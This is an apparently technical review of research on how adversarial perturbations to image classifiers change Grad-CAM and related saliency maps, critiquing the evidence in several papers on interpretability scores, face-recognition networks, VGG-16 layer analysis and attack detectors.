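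So when the badger map fades and the computer map brightens on these networks, the maps are largely showing the misclassification itself. Some such change had to happen once the label changed, so it isn't separate evidence about the cause. The maps also show where the change occurred and how it was divided between the two classes.

The bound applies to the two maps together, so one of them can change very little. Boopathy and colleagues tested this on the monkey image with an attack designed to change the label while keeping the monkey map close to the original. The pattern of the fish map changed even more than under ordinary PGD. A researcher who checks only the true-class map could conclude from such an image that the attack had not changed the explanation.

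### Where the pixels changed and where the map is hot

A heat map marks where a class gets its support, and a perturbation has a location of its own. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues use what they call an interpretability score:

$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\lVert B \circ \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

$B$ equals 1 in the hottest 30% of the map and 0 elsewhere. The numerator is therefore the Euclidean norm of the perturbation inside this hot region, and the denominator is its norm over the whole image. A score of 1 means the entire perturbation lies in the hot region.

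A perturbation of equal strength everywhere would have 30% of its squared strength in the hot region. The score is the square root of that share, so an attack whose strength doesn't depend on the heat map would score about 0.55.

Xu and colleagues computed the score for 5,000 ImageNet examples and four attacks. IFGSM is an iterated version of FGSM, and EAD is the Carlini–Wagner attack with an added penalty that leaves many pixel values unchanged. StrAttack, which much the same team introduced in *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), penalises the number of separate squares it alters. StrAttack had the highest scores and IFGSM the lowest, with the other two in between. Scores were similar whether the heat maps came from CAM, Grad-CAM++ or RISE, which covers random parts of the image.

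| Attack on ResNet-101 | Colour values changed | Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | 30,823 | 27 | highest |
| EAD | 66,584 | 60 | between |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 7 | between |
| IFGSM | 266,031 | 4 | lowest |

The ranking reflects differences between the attacks more than properties of the network. IFGSM, like FGSM, moves nearly every value by a similar amount, so it can hardly score far above 0.55. StrAttack is designed to concentrate its changes, and it makes much larger changes to the pixels it alters. Changes of 27 or 60 steps are well above the 8 steps at which most people noticed perturbations in the bird photographs, although a change to a few pixels may look different from one spread over the picture.

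The 2018 paper reports average scores over 500 images of 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.77 for StrAttack. Squaring these scores gives the share of the perturbation's squared strength that falls in the region the map highlights, roughly 42% and 59%. Even StrAttack, which was built to concentrate its perturbation, therefore leaves about two-fifths of the squared strength outside that region.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) still use the score in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, where they treat a higher score as a sign of a more explainable attack. They report that their attack scores higher than StrAttack on a ResNet-152 and on a vision transformer. However, they replace CAM with an adversarial saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most raise the network's score for the target class and lower its score for the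 true class. This makes a high score easier to get, because an attack that follows gradients tends to change those same pixels. They also note that on ordinary networks the perturbations fall only partly on the object.

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) found poor agreement between perturbations and Grad-CAM maps. They trained a network to find lung nodules in chest X-rays. For one X-ray, Grad-CAM highlighted the high-contrast edge of a nodule, which looks sensible, but an imperceptible perturbation that completely changed the output did not coincide with the highlighted area. They also report that perturbations to ImageNet photographs "often do not align" with the regions Grad-CAM marks, in this case for a network trained to resist attacks.

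Woods and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably show what drives the output, because it approximates a highly nonlinear network with a linear one. Their argument assumes that if an explanation were reliable, an attack would mainly change the highlighted pixels. That assumption is too strong. Each cell of a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a change outside the hot region can alter the activations inside it. An attack also targets the pixels where a small change moves the logits most, and these need not be on the object. And if the attack works mainly by promoting another class, the true class's map is the wrong place to look for it. The mismatch between the perturbation and the highlighted pixels therefore shows only that one can't locate the perturbation from a heat map, not that the map is wrong.

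Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured which parts of an image an attack depends on, as well as which parts it changes. They divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid and recomputed the attack many times, each time preventing it from changing different cells. A cell is important if the attack needs a larger perturbation when it can't change that cell. For an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel, the perturbation of one portrait was spread evenly over the whole image, but the attack depended mainly on the face.

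They also compared this attack with one that limits the perturbation's Euclidean size. The two attacks' maps of important cells overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76 on average, depending on the network and dataset, where 1 means identical. Their maps of changed pixels overlapped by only 0.47 to 0.67. Each average covers just ten samples, but the maps of important cells overlapped more in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Two attacks can therefore change quite different pixels and still rely on much the same parts of the image, so a score based on perturbation strength can miss the important regions.

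### Confining the attack to part of the image

If a region matters to an attack, an attack limited to that region should still work well. Xu and colleagues tested this by choosing the region once with their sensitivity scores and once with the heat map.

For the sensitivity scores, they discarded the least sensitive squares, which together held up to 30% of the total sensitivity, and reran each attack on the rest. The Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet-101 then changed 21,103 values, about 8% of the image, down from 268,117. It still succeeded every time, and the Euclidean size of the perturbation rose only from 0.697 to 0.727. For the other three attacks, the perturbation shrank, and the lowest success rate was 96.7%, for IFGSM. Much of the original perturbation was evidently unnecessary, and the leave-one-out scores can identify a sufficient part of it despite the problem of interactions.

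Xu and colleagues took an attack that makes a network classify a flatworm as a knot and restricted it to the hottest 30% of the clean image's heat map for "flatworm". The attack still worked, but the largest distortion in the image rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the original perturbation was also promoting "knot", and the region that supports "knot" lies elsewhere. A heat map for only the true class therefore misses part of what the attack uses.

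An attack confined to a smaller area can be expected to need somewhat more distortion. The sensitivity test suggests that the smaller area doesn't explain the whole increase, because the attacks in that test also had less room but needed hardly any more distortion. However, the heat-map figures come from one image and one attack. A fair control would confine the same attack to a random region of equal area and repeat this over many images. If the random region required just as much distortion, the flatworm's heat map would provide no information about the attack.

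### Which concepts the attack weakens

To identify the kinds of visual pattern an attack suppresses or promotes, which the class maps can't show, Xu and colleagues used network dissection. This existing technique checks whether individual feature maps respond to concepts that people have names for. It enlarges a feature map to the size of the image and keeps only its strongest activations, the top 5% over a whole dataset. It then compares the remaining area with areas that people have labelled as colours, textures, materials, parts, objects or scenes. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area. A feature map counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if it scores above the low threshold of 0.04.

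Researchers used PGD to attack a ResNet-152 on labelled images, then ranked the feature maps by how much their strongest areas changed. In most comparisons, the feature maps that changed most matched named concepts better than a random selection did (p < 0.05). The link was stronger in the deep layers, where more of the detectors respond to objects and parts.

Two targeted attacks show how a network's responses to particular concepts change. In the first, the network classifies a table lamp as a studio couch. An early feature map that responds to orange weakens, and in the deepest layer the lamp detectors weaken while the sofa detectors strengthen. In the second, the network classifies an airliner as a seashore. The airplane detectors weaken and the beach detectors strengthen, but the response to blue remains, as expected, since sky and sea are both blue.

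These are also chosen examples, but they add information that the four class maps could not. A CAM map must weaken when its class's logit falls, but a feature map labelled "lamp" doesn't have to, because the network could reach the same logits through changes in thousands of feature maps with no recognisable meaning.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether such feature maps contribute to the error by switching off ten that were both sensitive to attack and matched to a concept. On 1,000 test images, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, while switching off ten random feature maps left it at 40.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 78.2% to 75.9%. They call these results preliminary, and the protection is partial. With 100 attack steps, accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 15.7% for the unaltered network. Still, the experiment intervenes on the network rather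 than only visualizing it, and the random control suggests that the improvement depends on which feature maps are switched off.

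## Five face-recognition networks and the claim of a consistent shift

Most of the heat maps discussed so far explain a single photograph. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the average change by comparing the maps of clean and perturbed faces over a whole test set, for five networks. They report a "consistent shift" in the highlighted area and conclude that "neural networks fail because of a shifting behaviour in the region of participation", their term for that area. The maps did change in all five networks, but the paper's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that this shift causes the failures.

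### How the study measured a shift

Chakraborty and colleagues randomly chose 50 people from VGGFace2, which contains 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, and set aside a tenth of the images for testing. Their main accuracy figures are all consistent with a test set of 296 images, about six per person, so each image changes accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50, ResNet101, Inception v3 and Xception (a network derived from Inception), all pretrained on ImageNet. The team trained only the final dense layers to tell the 50 people apart. The convolutional layers, which supply all the spatial detail in a Grad-CAM map, were therefore trained on ImageNet's photographs and not on these faces.

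The team used FGSM attacks with ε set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. For the test-set results, they computed the perturbations on ResNet50 and gave the same perturbed images to all five networks, so the attack was white-box for ResNet50 and black-box for the other four. They also ran a white-box attack on each network, but describe the resulting heat maps for only one face.

To compare two heat maps, Chakraborty and colleagues turn SSIM into a measure of difference, the normalised inverted structural similarity index (NISSIM):

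$$\mathrm{NISSIM}_i = \frac{1 - \mathrm{SSIM}_i}{2}$$

Here $i$ is a test image, and SSIM compares its clean map with its perturbed one. The average over all $N$ test images at one attack strength is the mean observed dissimilarity (MOD):

$$\mathrm{MOD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{NISSIM}_i$$

At ε = 0.1, the MOD averaged over the five networks is 0.251. This corresponds to an SSIM of 1 − 2 × 0.251, or about 0.50, which is halfway between identical maps (SSIM of 1) and maps with no structural similarity (SSIM of 0). SSIM can go down to −1, but *eXIAA* (2025), which describes an attack on explanations, notes that people mostly clip it at 0. An SSIM of 0 gives a NISSIM of 0.5, so in practice few values fall in the upper half of the scale from 0 to 1.

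"Shift" is a loose name for this quantity, because SSIM doesn't track where a bright spot moves. If an attack halves every value in a heat map, nothing moves, but SSIM also compares brightness and contrast, and both terms drop to 0.8 (ignoring two small constants in the formula). The SSIM is then 0.64 and the NISSIM 0.18. If the maps are normalised first, the NISSIM is 0. Chakraborty and colleagues say they used the "raw" heat maps, which could mean unnormalised maps or maps not laid over the photograph.

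The third measure, variation in dissimilarity (VID), describes how much the shift varies between attack strengths. Write $d_\varepsilon$ for the dissimilarity at strength ε and $\bar d$ for its mean over the $m$ strengths:

$$\mathrm{VID} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\varepsilon}\left(d_\varepsilon - \bar d\right)^2}$$

The paper calls this a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. It plots VID as distributions and gives no values. Applying the formula to each network's mean shifts at the four attack strengths gives 0.011 for VGG16, 0.047 for Xception, 0.056 for Inception v3, 0.063 for ResNet50 and 0.069 for ResNet101. Chakraborty and colleagues take a low value as a sign of a stable network, and VGG16 has the lowest. But Xception and Inception v3 also have lower values than the two ResNets, even though they lose far more accuracy. Their maps had already changed a lot under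 the weakest attack, so stronger attacks had less left to change. A network whose maps were completely scrambled at every strength would also have a VID near zero.

### Half of the shift comes before any loss of accuracy

The paper prints accuracy and MOD in separate tables. In the table below, each cell gives the accuracy first and the MOD second.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
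|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% / 0 | 91.6% / 0.099 | 90.9% / 0.117 | 89.9% / 0.122 | 89.9% / 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% / 0 | 91.9% / 0.128 | 88.5% / 0.242 | 78.0% / 0.269 | 70.6% / 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% / 0 | 92.2% / 0.085 | 89.2% / 0.208 | 75.3% / 0.245 | 61.8% / 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% / 0 | 88.5% / 0.161 | 57.1% / 0.276 | 35.1% / 0.297 | 25.3% / 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.6% / 0 | 92.6% / 0.162 | 81.4% / 0.255 | 69.6% / 0.273 | 56.4% / 0.280 |
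| Mean | 90.9% / 0 | 91.3% / 0.127 | 81.4% / 0.220 | 69.6% / 0.241 | 60.8% / 0.251 |

At ε = 0.01, the mean shift is already 0.127, half its value at ε = 0.1, and mean accuracy is slightly higher than on clean images. Between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, however, the mean shift grows by only 0.03 while accuracy drops by more than 20 points. For Inception v3, the shift is slightly smaller at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.075, but the network misidentifies another tenth of the faces.

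These accuracies are for images without preprocessing. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern on preprocessed images, with a mean accuracy of 90.0% on clean images, 89.7% at ε = 0.01 and 62.4% at ε = 0.1. They don't specify which set the MOD values come from, but it makes little difference to the argument.

ResNet50's heat maps can change a great deal even for faces that the network still identifies correctly, at least if accuracy and MOD come from the same images. At ε = 0.05, ResNet50 misidentifies 11.5% of the faces and has a mean shift of 0.242. If every misidentified face had the highest possible NISSIM of 1, those faces would contribute only 0.115 to the mean, so more than half of the shift must come from correctly identified faces. With 0.5 as a more realistic maximum, the correctly identified faces have an average shift of at least 0.21, which corresponds to an SSIM of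 about 0.58 at most.

The size of the shift also poorly predicts how much accuracy different networks lose. At ε = 0.1, ResNet50 and Inception v3 have almost the same shift, 0.292 and 0.296, but ResNet50 loses 20 points of accuracy and Inception v3 loses 63. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to architecture, saying that networks they class as deep (VGG16 and the ResNets) lose less accuracy for a given shift than networks they class as wide (Inception v3 and Xception). That may be true, but it would mean that something other than the shift determines how many errors occur. The comparison also includes only three deep networks and two wide ones. VGG16 has the fewest layers of the five and loses the least accuracy, so depth is an unlikely reason for its result. ResNet101, the deeper of the two ResNets, loses more accuracy than ResNet50 on the images without preprocessing and less on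 the preprocessed ones.

### VGG16 and the case for the explanation

VGG16 is the paper's best evidence for its conclusion. Its maps change least at the three higher attack strengths, with a MOD of 0.127 at ε = 0.1 against 0.262 to 0.296 for the others, and it loses only two points of accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues reason that its shift was smaller, so it was less likely to fail. Inception v3 has the largest shift at ε = 0.1 and the largest loss of accuracy. If we rank the five networks by MOD and by loss of accuracy at that strength, the rank correlation is 0.7, or 0.9 with the accuracies on preprocessed images. Within each network, shift and errors mostly grow together as the attack gets stronger.

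Five networks are too few to conclude much from a correlation, but I don't expect this one to disappear with more networks, because a stronger perturbation should change both the Grad-CAM maps and the labels.

A common cause would produce the same pattern, because a perturbation that barely disturbs a network will change neither its heat maps nor its labels much. The perturbations came from ResNet50, so the VGG16 row measures how well they transfer to VGG16, and they evidently transfer badly. The white-box example fits this reading. When the team attacked VGG16 through its own gradients, the network misidentified the face at every strength and the highlighted region changed clearly as ε grew, so its maps are not stable under attack in general.

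The explanation could still hold if only large shifts cause errors, but each network would then need its own threshold, and the heat maps don't show where it lies. Harmless small shifts would account for VGG16 and for all five networks at ε = 0.01. In ResNet50, however, the harmless range would have to reach at least 0.24, where the network loses two points, while Xception loses 11 points at 0.255 and Inception v3 loses 31 at 0.276.

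Chakraborty and colleagues do not test whether, at a single attack strength, faces whose label changed had larger shifts than faces whose label did not. They computed a NISSIM for every test image, so they had the data for this comparison, but they report only means and distributions.

### A shift in every network, but in no fixed direction

"Consistent shift" means that the clean and perturbed maps differ, on average, in every network tested, though not always in the same way. In some images the background becomes highlighted; in others the highlighted area expands or shrinks. In the white-box example, the map for Inception v3 concentrated on the forehead, and at higher ε the bright and dark areas partly swapped. The maps for Xception spread into the background, and those for ResNet101 changed much less.

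Chakraborty and colleagues call the effect "non-deterministic", meaning that nobody can predict from an adversarial image how its map will move, although the same image and network always give the same map. They base this claim on their impression from looking at the maps, and didn't try to build a predictor.

The first finding supports the claim that maps usually change under an FGSM attack. The second counts against any general account in which attacks work by drawing a network's attention to the background, or away from the face. If the region can grow, shrink or move in any direction and the result is still an error, a researcher can infer little from the movement in one picture about how attacks work in another.

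The first finding is also easy to obtain, because any perturbation alters the activations used to compute the map, making some difference almost certain. The zeros in the clean column can't serve as a baseline because they come from comparing each map with itself.

### What the figures leave open

The paper doesn't specify which class the maps explain. It mentions removing "the last classification layer" to reach the gradients, which probably means the softmax, because removing the whole layer would leave no logit for any of the 50 people. If the team mapped the correct person each time, the MOD values describe true-class maps. If it mapped whichever person the network predicted, as common Grad-CAM code does by default, every new error adds a comparison between maps for two different people.

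This matters little at ε = 0.01. Each network identified at least 77% of the faces correctly both before and after the attack, and for those faces both maps are for the same person under either choice. At ε = 0.1 it could matter a lot. Inception v3 then misidentifies three faces in four, so most of its comparisons might be between maps for different people, as with the heron and the boat. In that case the errors would be causing part of the shift, rather than the shift causing the errors.

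The paper also doesn't test random noise of the same strength, as a later experiment on VGG-16 does. This omission is more serious because the accuracy figures are unusual. An attack normally does most damage to the network whose gradients were used to create it. But at ε = 0.1, ResNet50, which supplied the gradients, loses less accuracy than three of the four other networks given the same perturbations. With preprocessing, ResNet101 loses slightly less than ResNet50, but Inception v3 and Xception still lose more than twice as much.

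The attack on ResNet50 is also surprisingly weak. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that FGSM fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 93% of images at ε = 4/255. If the face study measured ε on a scale from 0 to 1, its strongest attack was about six times as large, yet ResNet50 still identified 71% of the faces. Part of the reason may be that telling 50 people apart is easier than sorting images into 1,000 classes. The perturbations may also have lost some of their adversarial direction between the gradient calculation and the test, so that Inception v3 and Xception were reacting mainly to noise. Testing those two networks on random noise would have shown whether they were.

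Whether anyone could see the perturbations also depends on the scale of ε. Chakraborty and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as invisible to the human eye but give ε without a scale. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much noise an attack adds but not whether people notice it.

| ε in the study | Steps out of 255, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Steps out of 255, if pixels run from −1 to 1 | Mean change in accuracy |
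|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.3 | +0.5 points |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 6.4 | −9.5 points |
| 0.075 | 19.1 | 9.6 | −21.3 points |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 12.8 | −30.1 points |

On either scale, only the attack at ε = 0.01 is below the level that most of Redgrave and Czajka's volunteers noticed. That attack did not reduce accuracy on average, though the paper shows that it fooled a network on at least one face. The large average losses all come from perturbations that many people would probably see.

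Two smaller gaps affect the comparison between networks. The team drew maps for every layer but doesn't say which layer the MOD values come from. It also doesn't report training any network more than once, so we can't tell whether a second ResNet50 would have had the same shift as the first.

### How later papers use the shift

Lorenz and colleagues cite the consistent shift as background and say the earlier study showed that misclassification correlates with a shift in the centre of attention. But that study measured neither the centre of a map nor the correlation between shifts and errors.

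Lorenz and colleagues' own experiment provides evidence against a consistent shift for one attack. They compared Grad-CAM maps before and after four attacks, using two ResNets and a vision transformer on everyday photographs. DeepFool, the attack from the Eigen-CAM test, succeeded on every image in every setting, yet most of its heat maps stayed very similar to the clean ones. A good number of samples did change noticeably. Together with the faces that ResNet50 still recognised despite altered maps, this suggests that a large shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error.

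Lorenz and colleagues still include the shift in their definition of an adversarial example, which requires the perturbed image's attention map to differ from the clean image's. Any difference satisfies this condition, so it doesn't distinguish DeepFool's near-identical maps from completely rearranged ones.

Most attack papers from 2026 again rely on example images. *STROKE* shows shifted maps for a few images on a ResNet50. Its attack paints thin, visible coloured bars over roughly 2% of the image. The bars may cover part of what the clean map highlighted, and that alone could cause some of the shift.

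In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) change only the pixels along two crossing lines, about 1% of the image, by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Their maps for elephants, stop signs, boats and other objects become more diffuse or move off the object, which they describe as consistent with the loss of accuracy. The networks are vision transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM was designed for. Hu, Han and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible in the title, but in the appendix they do not treat a successful attack as evidence of that, and they note that the tests with human viewers are incomplete.

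In *XSPA*, Hu and colleagues compared success rates by running their attack with three random seeds on 300 images and computing confidence intervals from 20,000 resamplings of those images. They gave no numbers for the heat maps, although they had the same 300 images available.

A few selected images are enough to show that an attack can move the map off the elephant, but not how often this happens. Striking cases are easy to find in a large test set. *STROKE* uses 500 ImageNet images for its main evaluation, so even if the map moved dramatically in only 5% of them, there would be 25 to choose from.

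Selected images can just as easily give the opposite impression. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), which presents a network trained to withstand perturbations, shows selected images in which the red area of the heat map stays in about the same place from ε = 0.05 to 0.15, while accuracy falls. The same figures include random noise, and at a standard deviation of 0.15 the maps for all the images clearly shift. A reader who saw only these figures might conclude that random noise moves heat maps and adversarial attacks don't.

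Careful wording helps, but papers tend not to maintain it. *CARD* (2026), a defence that trains a small network to imitate a robust one, first limits its claim to "the visualized examples", where the small network's maps concentrate on the object. In the next paragraph, it drops that limit and says the small network "attends more consistently" to relevant regions. It also treats the similarity of the maps as a sign of why the small network is robust.

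The attack in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* adds a second object to the scene. In addition to using maps, the researchers test whether that object matters by removing it and measuring how the prediction for the target class changes.

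## VGG-16 layer by layer, with random noise for comparison

The MOD figures from the five face-recognition networks are hard to interpret without a baseline. Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) used random noise as a baseline in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*. They gave VGG-16 a clean image, an adversarial version, and a version with noise of the same overall strength, then compared heat maps at each convolutional layer. The adversarial perturbations changed the maps more than the noise did.

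### Matching the noise to the attack

Renkhoff and colleagues picked five images at random from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and attacked them with DLFuzz, a tool for finding errors in neural networks. DLFuzz looks for the perturbation, within a size limit, that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j$$

Here $c$ is the network's score for its original prediction, the $c_i$ are its scores for $K$ leading candidate classes, and the $n_j$ are the activations of $m$ selected neurons. The constant $\lambda$ weights the activations. DLFuzz both pushes the image towards other classes and raises neuron activations, on the assumption that activating more neurons exposes more errors. It found an adversarial example for 48% of the images.

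The team compared each perturbation with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation, then repeated the comparison with the perturbations scaled to 25%, 50%, 200% and 400% of their original strength. The paper doesn't give the perturbation size limit on the 0–255 pixel scale, so it is unclear whether people would notice the perturbations.

The Gaussian noise matches the attack in amount but not in spatial arrangement. It varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas DLFuzz perturbations usually form clusters, according to *NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper from the same group. When neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, a filter that sums them tends to preserve the change, while independent changes largely cancel. A clustered perturbation might therefore move the heat maps more than Gaussian noise even if it weren't adversarial.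 A perturbation computed for a different photograph would have been a useful second control, because it would keep the clusters without being aimed at the image under test.

### Larger deviations, mostly in deeper layers

Renkhoff and colleagues compare two heat maps $H_1$ and $H_2$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(H_1, H_2) = \frac{H_1 \cdot H_2}{\lVert H_1 \rVert \, \lVert H_2 \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that both maps have the same pattern, even if one is much fainter. Unlike SSIM, this measure doesn't change when a map fades uniformly.

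On average, adversarial perturbations made the maps less similar to the clean maps than random noise did, and the similarity varied more. The deviation was largest in Block4_conv1 and Block5_conv1, the first layers of VGG-16's last two convolutional blocks. Deeper layers generally deviated more than shallow ones under both adversarial perturbations and random noise. Tan and colleagues describe Block5_conv1 as sensitive to both kinds of perturbation, so part of its large deviation isn't specific to attacks.

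The noise comparison is better evidence than a comparison with clean images alone, but the gap between adversarial and noisy images could be largely due to which class was mapped, and Renkhoff and colleagues don't specify this. The adversarial images were selected because their labels had changed, while the noisy images usually kept theirs. If each map was for the predicted class, the adversarial comparison would be between maps for two different classes, while the noise comparison would mostly be between maps for the same class. In the heron and boat network, the maps for the heron class before and after the attack have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the maps for the predicted classes have a similarity of 0.20.

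DLFuzz may also exaggerate the effect, because it rewards high activations whether or not they contribute to the error, and Grad-CAM builds its maps from activations. An attack without this reward might fool VGG-16 while changing the maps less. DeepFool left most maps nearly unchanged in tests by Lorenz and colleagues, although those tests used other networks.

Renkhoff and colleagues report that the deviations at 25%, 200% and 400% attack strength were very similar, and that those at 50% and 100% were almost identical. In the follow-up, Tan and colleagues found larger deviations at 25% than at 200% or 400%. One would expect the map to approach the clean map as the perturbation shrinks. Neither paper explains why the weakest perturbation had one of the largest effects, and a processing error is possible.

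The formula printed for the heat maps raises a separate problem:

$$H(S) = R\left[\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial J(S)}{\partial \theta_l}\right)\right]$$

$J$ is the classification loss for image $S$, $\theta_l$ are the parameters of layer $l$, and $R$ reshapes the result to the size of the image. (The paper omits the derivative sign in the numerator.) The formula contains no activations, so it differs from standard Grad-CAM, and taking the sign discards the magnitude of every gradient.

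The formula also has no obvious way to produce a location. Block5_conv1 has about 2.4 million filter weights, and each filter slides across the whole image, so a weight isn't tied to any one location. Reshaping these gradients into a picture wouldn't show which regions the network relied on. Since Renkhoff and colleagues call their maps Grad-CAM throughout, the formula may misdescribe what their code computes. If it is accurate, the similarities measure something other than a shift in the highlighted region.

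### What a "compromised" layer means

Renkhoff and colleagues call a layer compromised if the adversarial image's heat map deviates from the clean map by more than the median deviation under Gaussian noise at that layer. By definition, about half of the noisy images exceed this median, so a layer has about a 50% chance of counting as compromised from noise alone. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so an average of 6.5 would count as compromised in a noisy image.

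In a two-page conference version from 2022, Renkhoff and colleagues report a 40% chance of compromising a layer at DLFuzz's standard strength and 80% at double strength, based on 93 adversarial examples from 1,000 images. The 40% figure is below the 50% expected from noise. Taken literally, it means a standard adversarial perturbation is less likely than matched noise to move a layer's map past the threshold.

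The overall figure of 40% is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that adversarial images had noticeably lower median similarity in most layers. If the adversarial median in a layer is below the noisy median, at least half of the adversarial images must fall below the threshold there. The rates in the remaining layers would then have to be much lower to bring the overall figure down to 40%. The medians may come from a different mix of attack strengths, but the paper doesn't mention this.

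The 80% figure shows a difference between attack and noise, but an alarm set at the same threshold would go off for half of the noisy images as well as 80% of the doubled perturbations. The conference version is clear about which attack strengths its figures refer to. The longer 2023 version describes the figures differently, giving 40% for the weakest attacks and 80% for strengths above 2 or below 0.25, although 0.25 was the weakest strength tested.

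Renkhoff and colleagues also conclude that an attack needs to compromise only a few layers to mislead the network. But noisy images have more than three compromised layers on average, and the network usually classifies them as before, so finding two or three in a misclassified image is not evidence that those layers caused the error. Some misclassified images had no compromised layers at all. Their labels changed although no layer's map deviated more than it typically does under noise, so for those images at least, an unusually large shift was not necessary for the error.

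### Does the damage lie in the dense layers?

Renkhoff and colleagues look for vulnerable convolutional layers, whereas *Eigen-CAM* infers from its two DeepFool examples that adversarial noise mostly affects the dense layers after the convolutional ones. Its maps hardly changed in those examples. They project the features of the last convolutional layer onto their first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most.

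Such a map can stay the same even when the features cause the error. Suppose, for example, that a network has three feature maps, each active at a different position, with values of 10, 1.0 and 0.8. The first supports "dog" and "wolf" equally, the second supports only "dog", and the third only "wolf". If each logit is the sum of the supporting values, the logits are 11.0 for "dog" and 10.8 for "wolf". A perturbation that swaps the two small values also swaps the logits, so the prediction changes from "dog" to "wolf".

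| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | "Dog" logit | "Wolf" logit | Peak of Eigen-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10, at map 1's position |
| Perturbed image | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10, at map 1's position |

The first principal component contains only map 1, so the Eigen-CAM map is exactly the same before and after the perturbation. But the convolutional features did change, by less than 3% overall, and this change caused the whole error, since the final layer did the same sum both times.

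The dense layers can't introduce the error by themselves, because an attack on pixels reaches them only through the features. They may amplify a small change in the features into a large change in the logits, but the Eigen-CAM result could support no stronger claim than that. Attacks also don't need several dense layers, since they fool ResNets, which have a single linear layer after the convolutional part.

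Testing for amplification would require measuring how far the activations move at each layer, relative to their size, under both DeepFool and matched noise. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, describe the features of an adversarial image as drifting gradually away from those of the original from layer to layer. If so, there would be no sudden break at the dense layers. They use this idea to justify their detector but don't measure the drift. Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence that convolutional features change in ways related to the error. Their attack on a ResNet-152 weakened lamp detectors and strengthened sofa detectors.

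Layer-by-layer Grad-CAM maps can't show which layer a deviation comes from, because the gradients used at an early layer have passed back through every later layer, including the dense ones. A deviation at Block4_conv1 may therefore come from the activations there or from how later layers respond to them. Recomputing the map with the clean image's activations and the perturbed image's gradients, and then the other way round, could separate the two effects.

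### Detecting an attack without the clean image

A heat map can help detect an attack if it differs systematically between clean and adversarial images, even if it doesn't explain the error. But someone defending a network has no clean version of the incoming image to compare it with, so a detector can't measure the shift in the heat map directly and needs a substitute for it.

Tan and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the clean image. They compressed the input with principal component analysis, keeping 99% of the information, and treated the remainder as noise. They then made at least 50 copies of the cleaned image, each with similar random noise added, and checked whether the original input's map at Block5_conv1 deviated more than the maps of the noisy copies. They found this method unreliable.

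Their alternative, NoiseCAM, doesn't need a clean image. It combines Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, at VGG-16's third convolutional layer. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight, while LayerCAM gives each position its own. NoiseCAM subtracts the LayerCAM weights from the Grad-CAM++ weights, so its map should mostly show noise that LayerCAM filters out. The detector reports an attack if the map contains more than three clusters. In one example, VGG-16 classifies a perturbed image of a space shuttle as a lampshade. The NoiseCAM map highlights the perturbation in that image, but is blank for the clean image and for one with Gaussian noise.

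Tan and colleagues report higher accuracy for NoiseCAM than for the first method, in a chart without stated percentages. They tested one network and one attack. NoiseCAM counts clusters, which DLFuzz perturbations tend to form, so it might miss an attack that spreads its changes more evenly.

Yang and colleagues look at how the importance scores of a single image are distributed. They set each pixel to zero in turn and record how much the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

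$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$. The leave-one-out test by Xu and colleagues instead restores the original pixels, so it requires the clean image. The scores of adversarial images are usually more spread out, and the detector measures this spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The full version, ML-LOO, does the same for neurons in intermediate layers and uses a logistic regression, trained on 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals, to combine the results.

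The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of objects and animals, ML-LOO trained and tested on the same attack scored 0.995 on Carlini–Wagner, 0.999 on PGD and 0.997 on FGSM.

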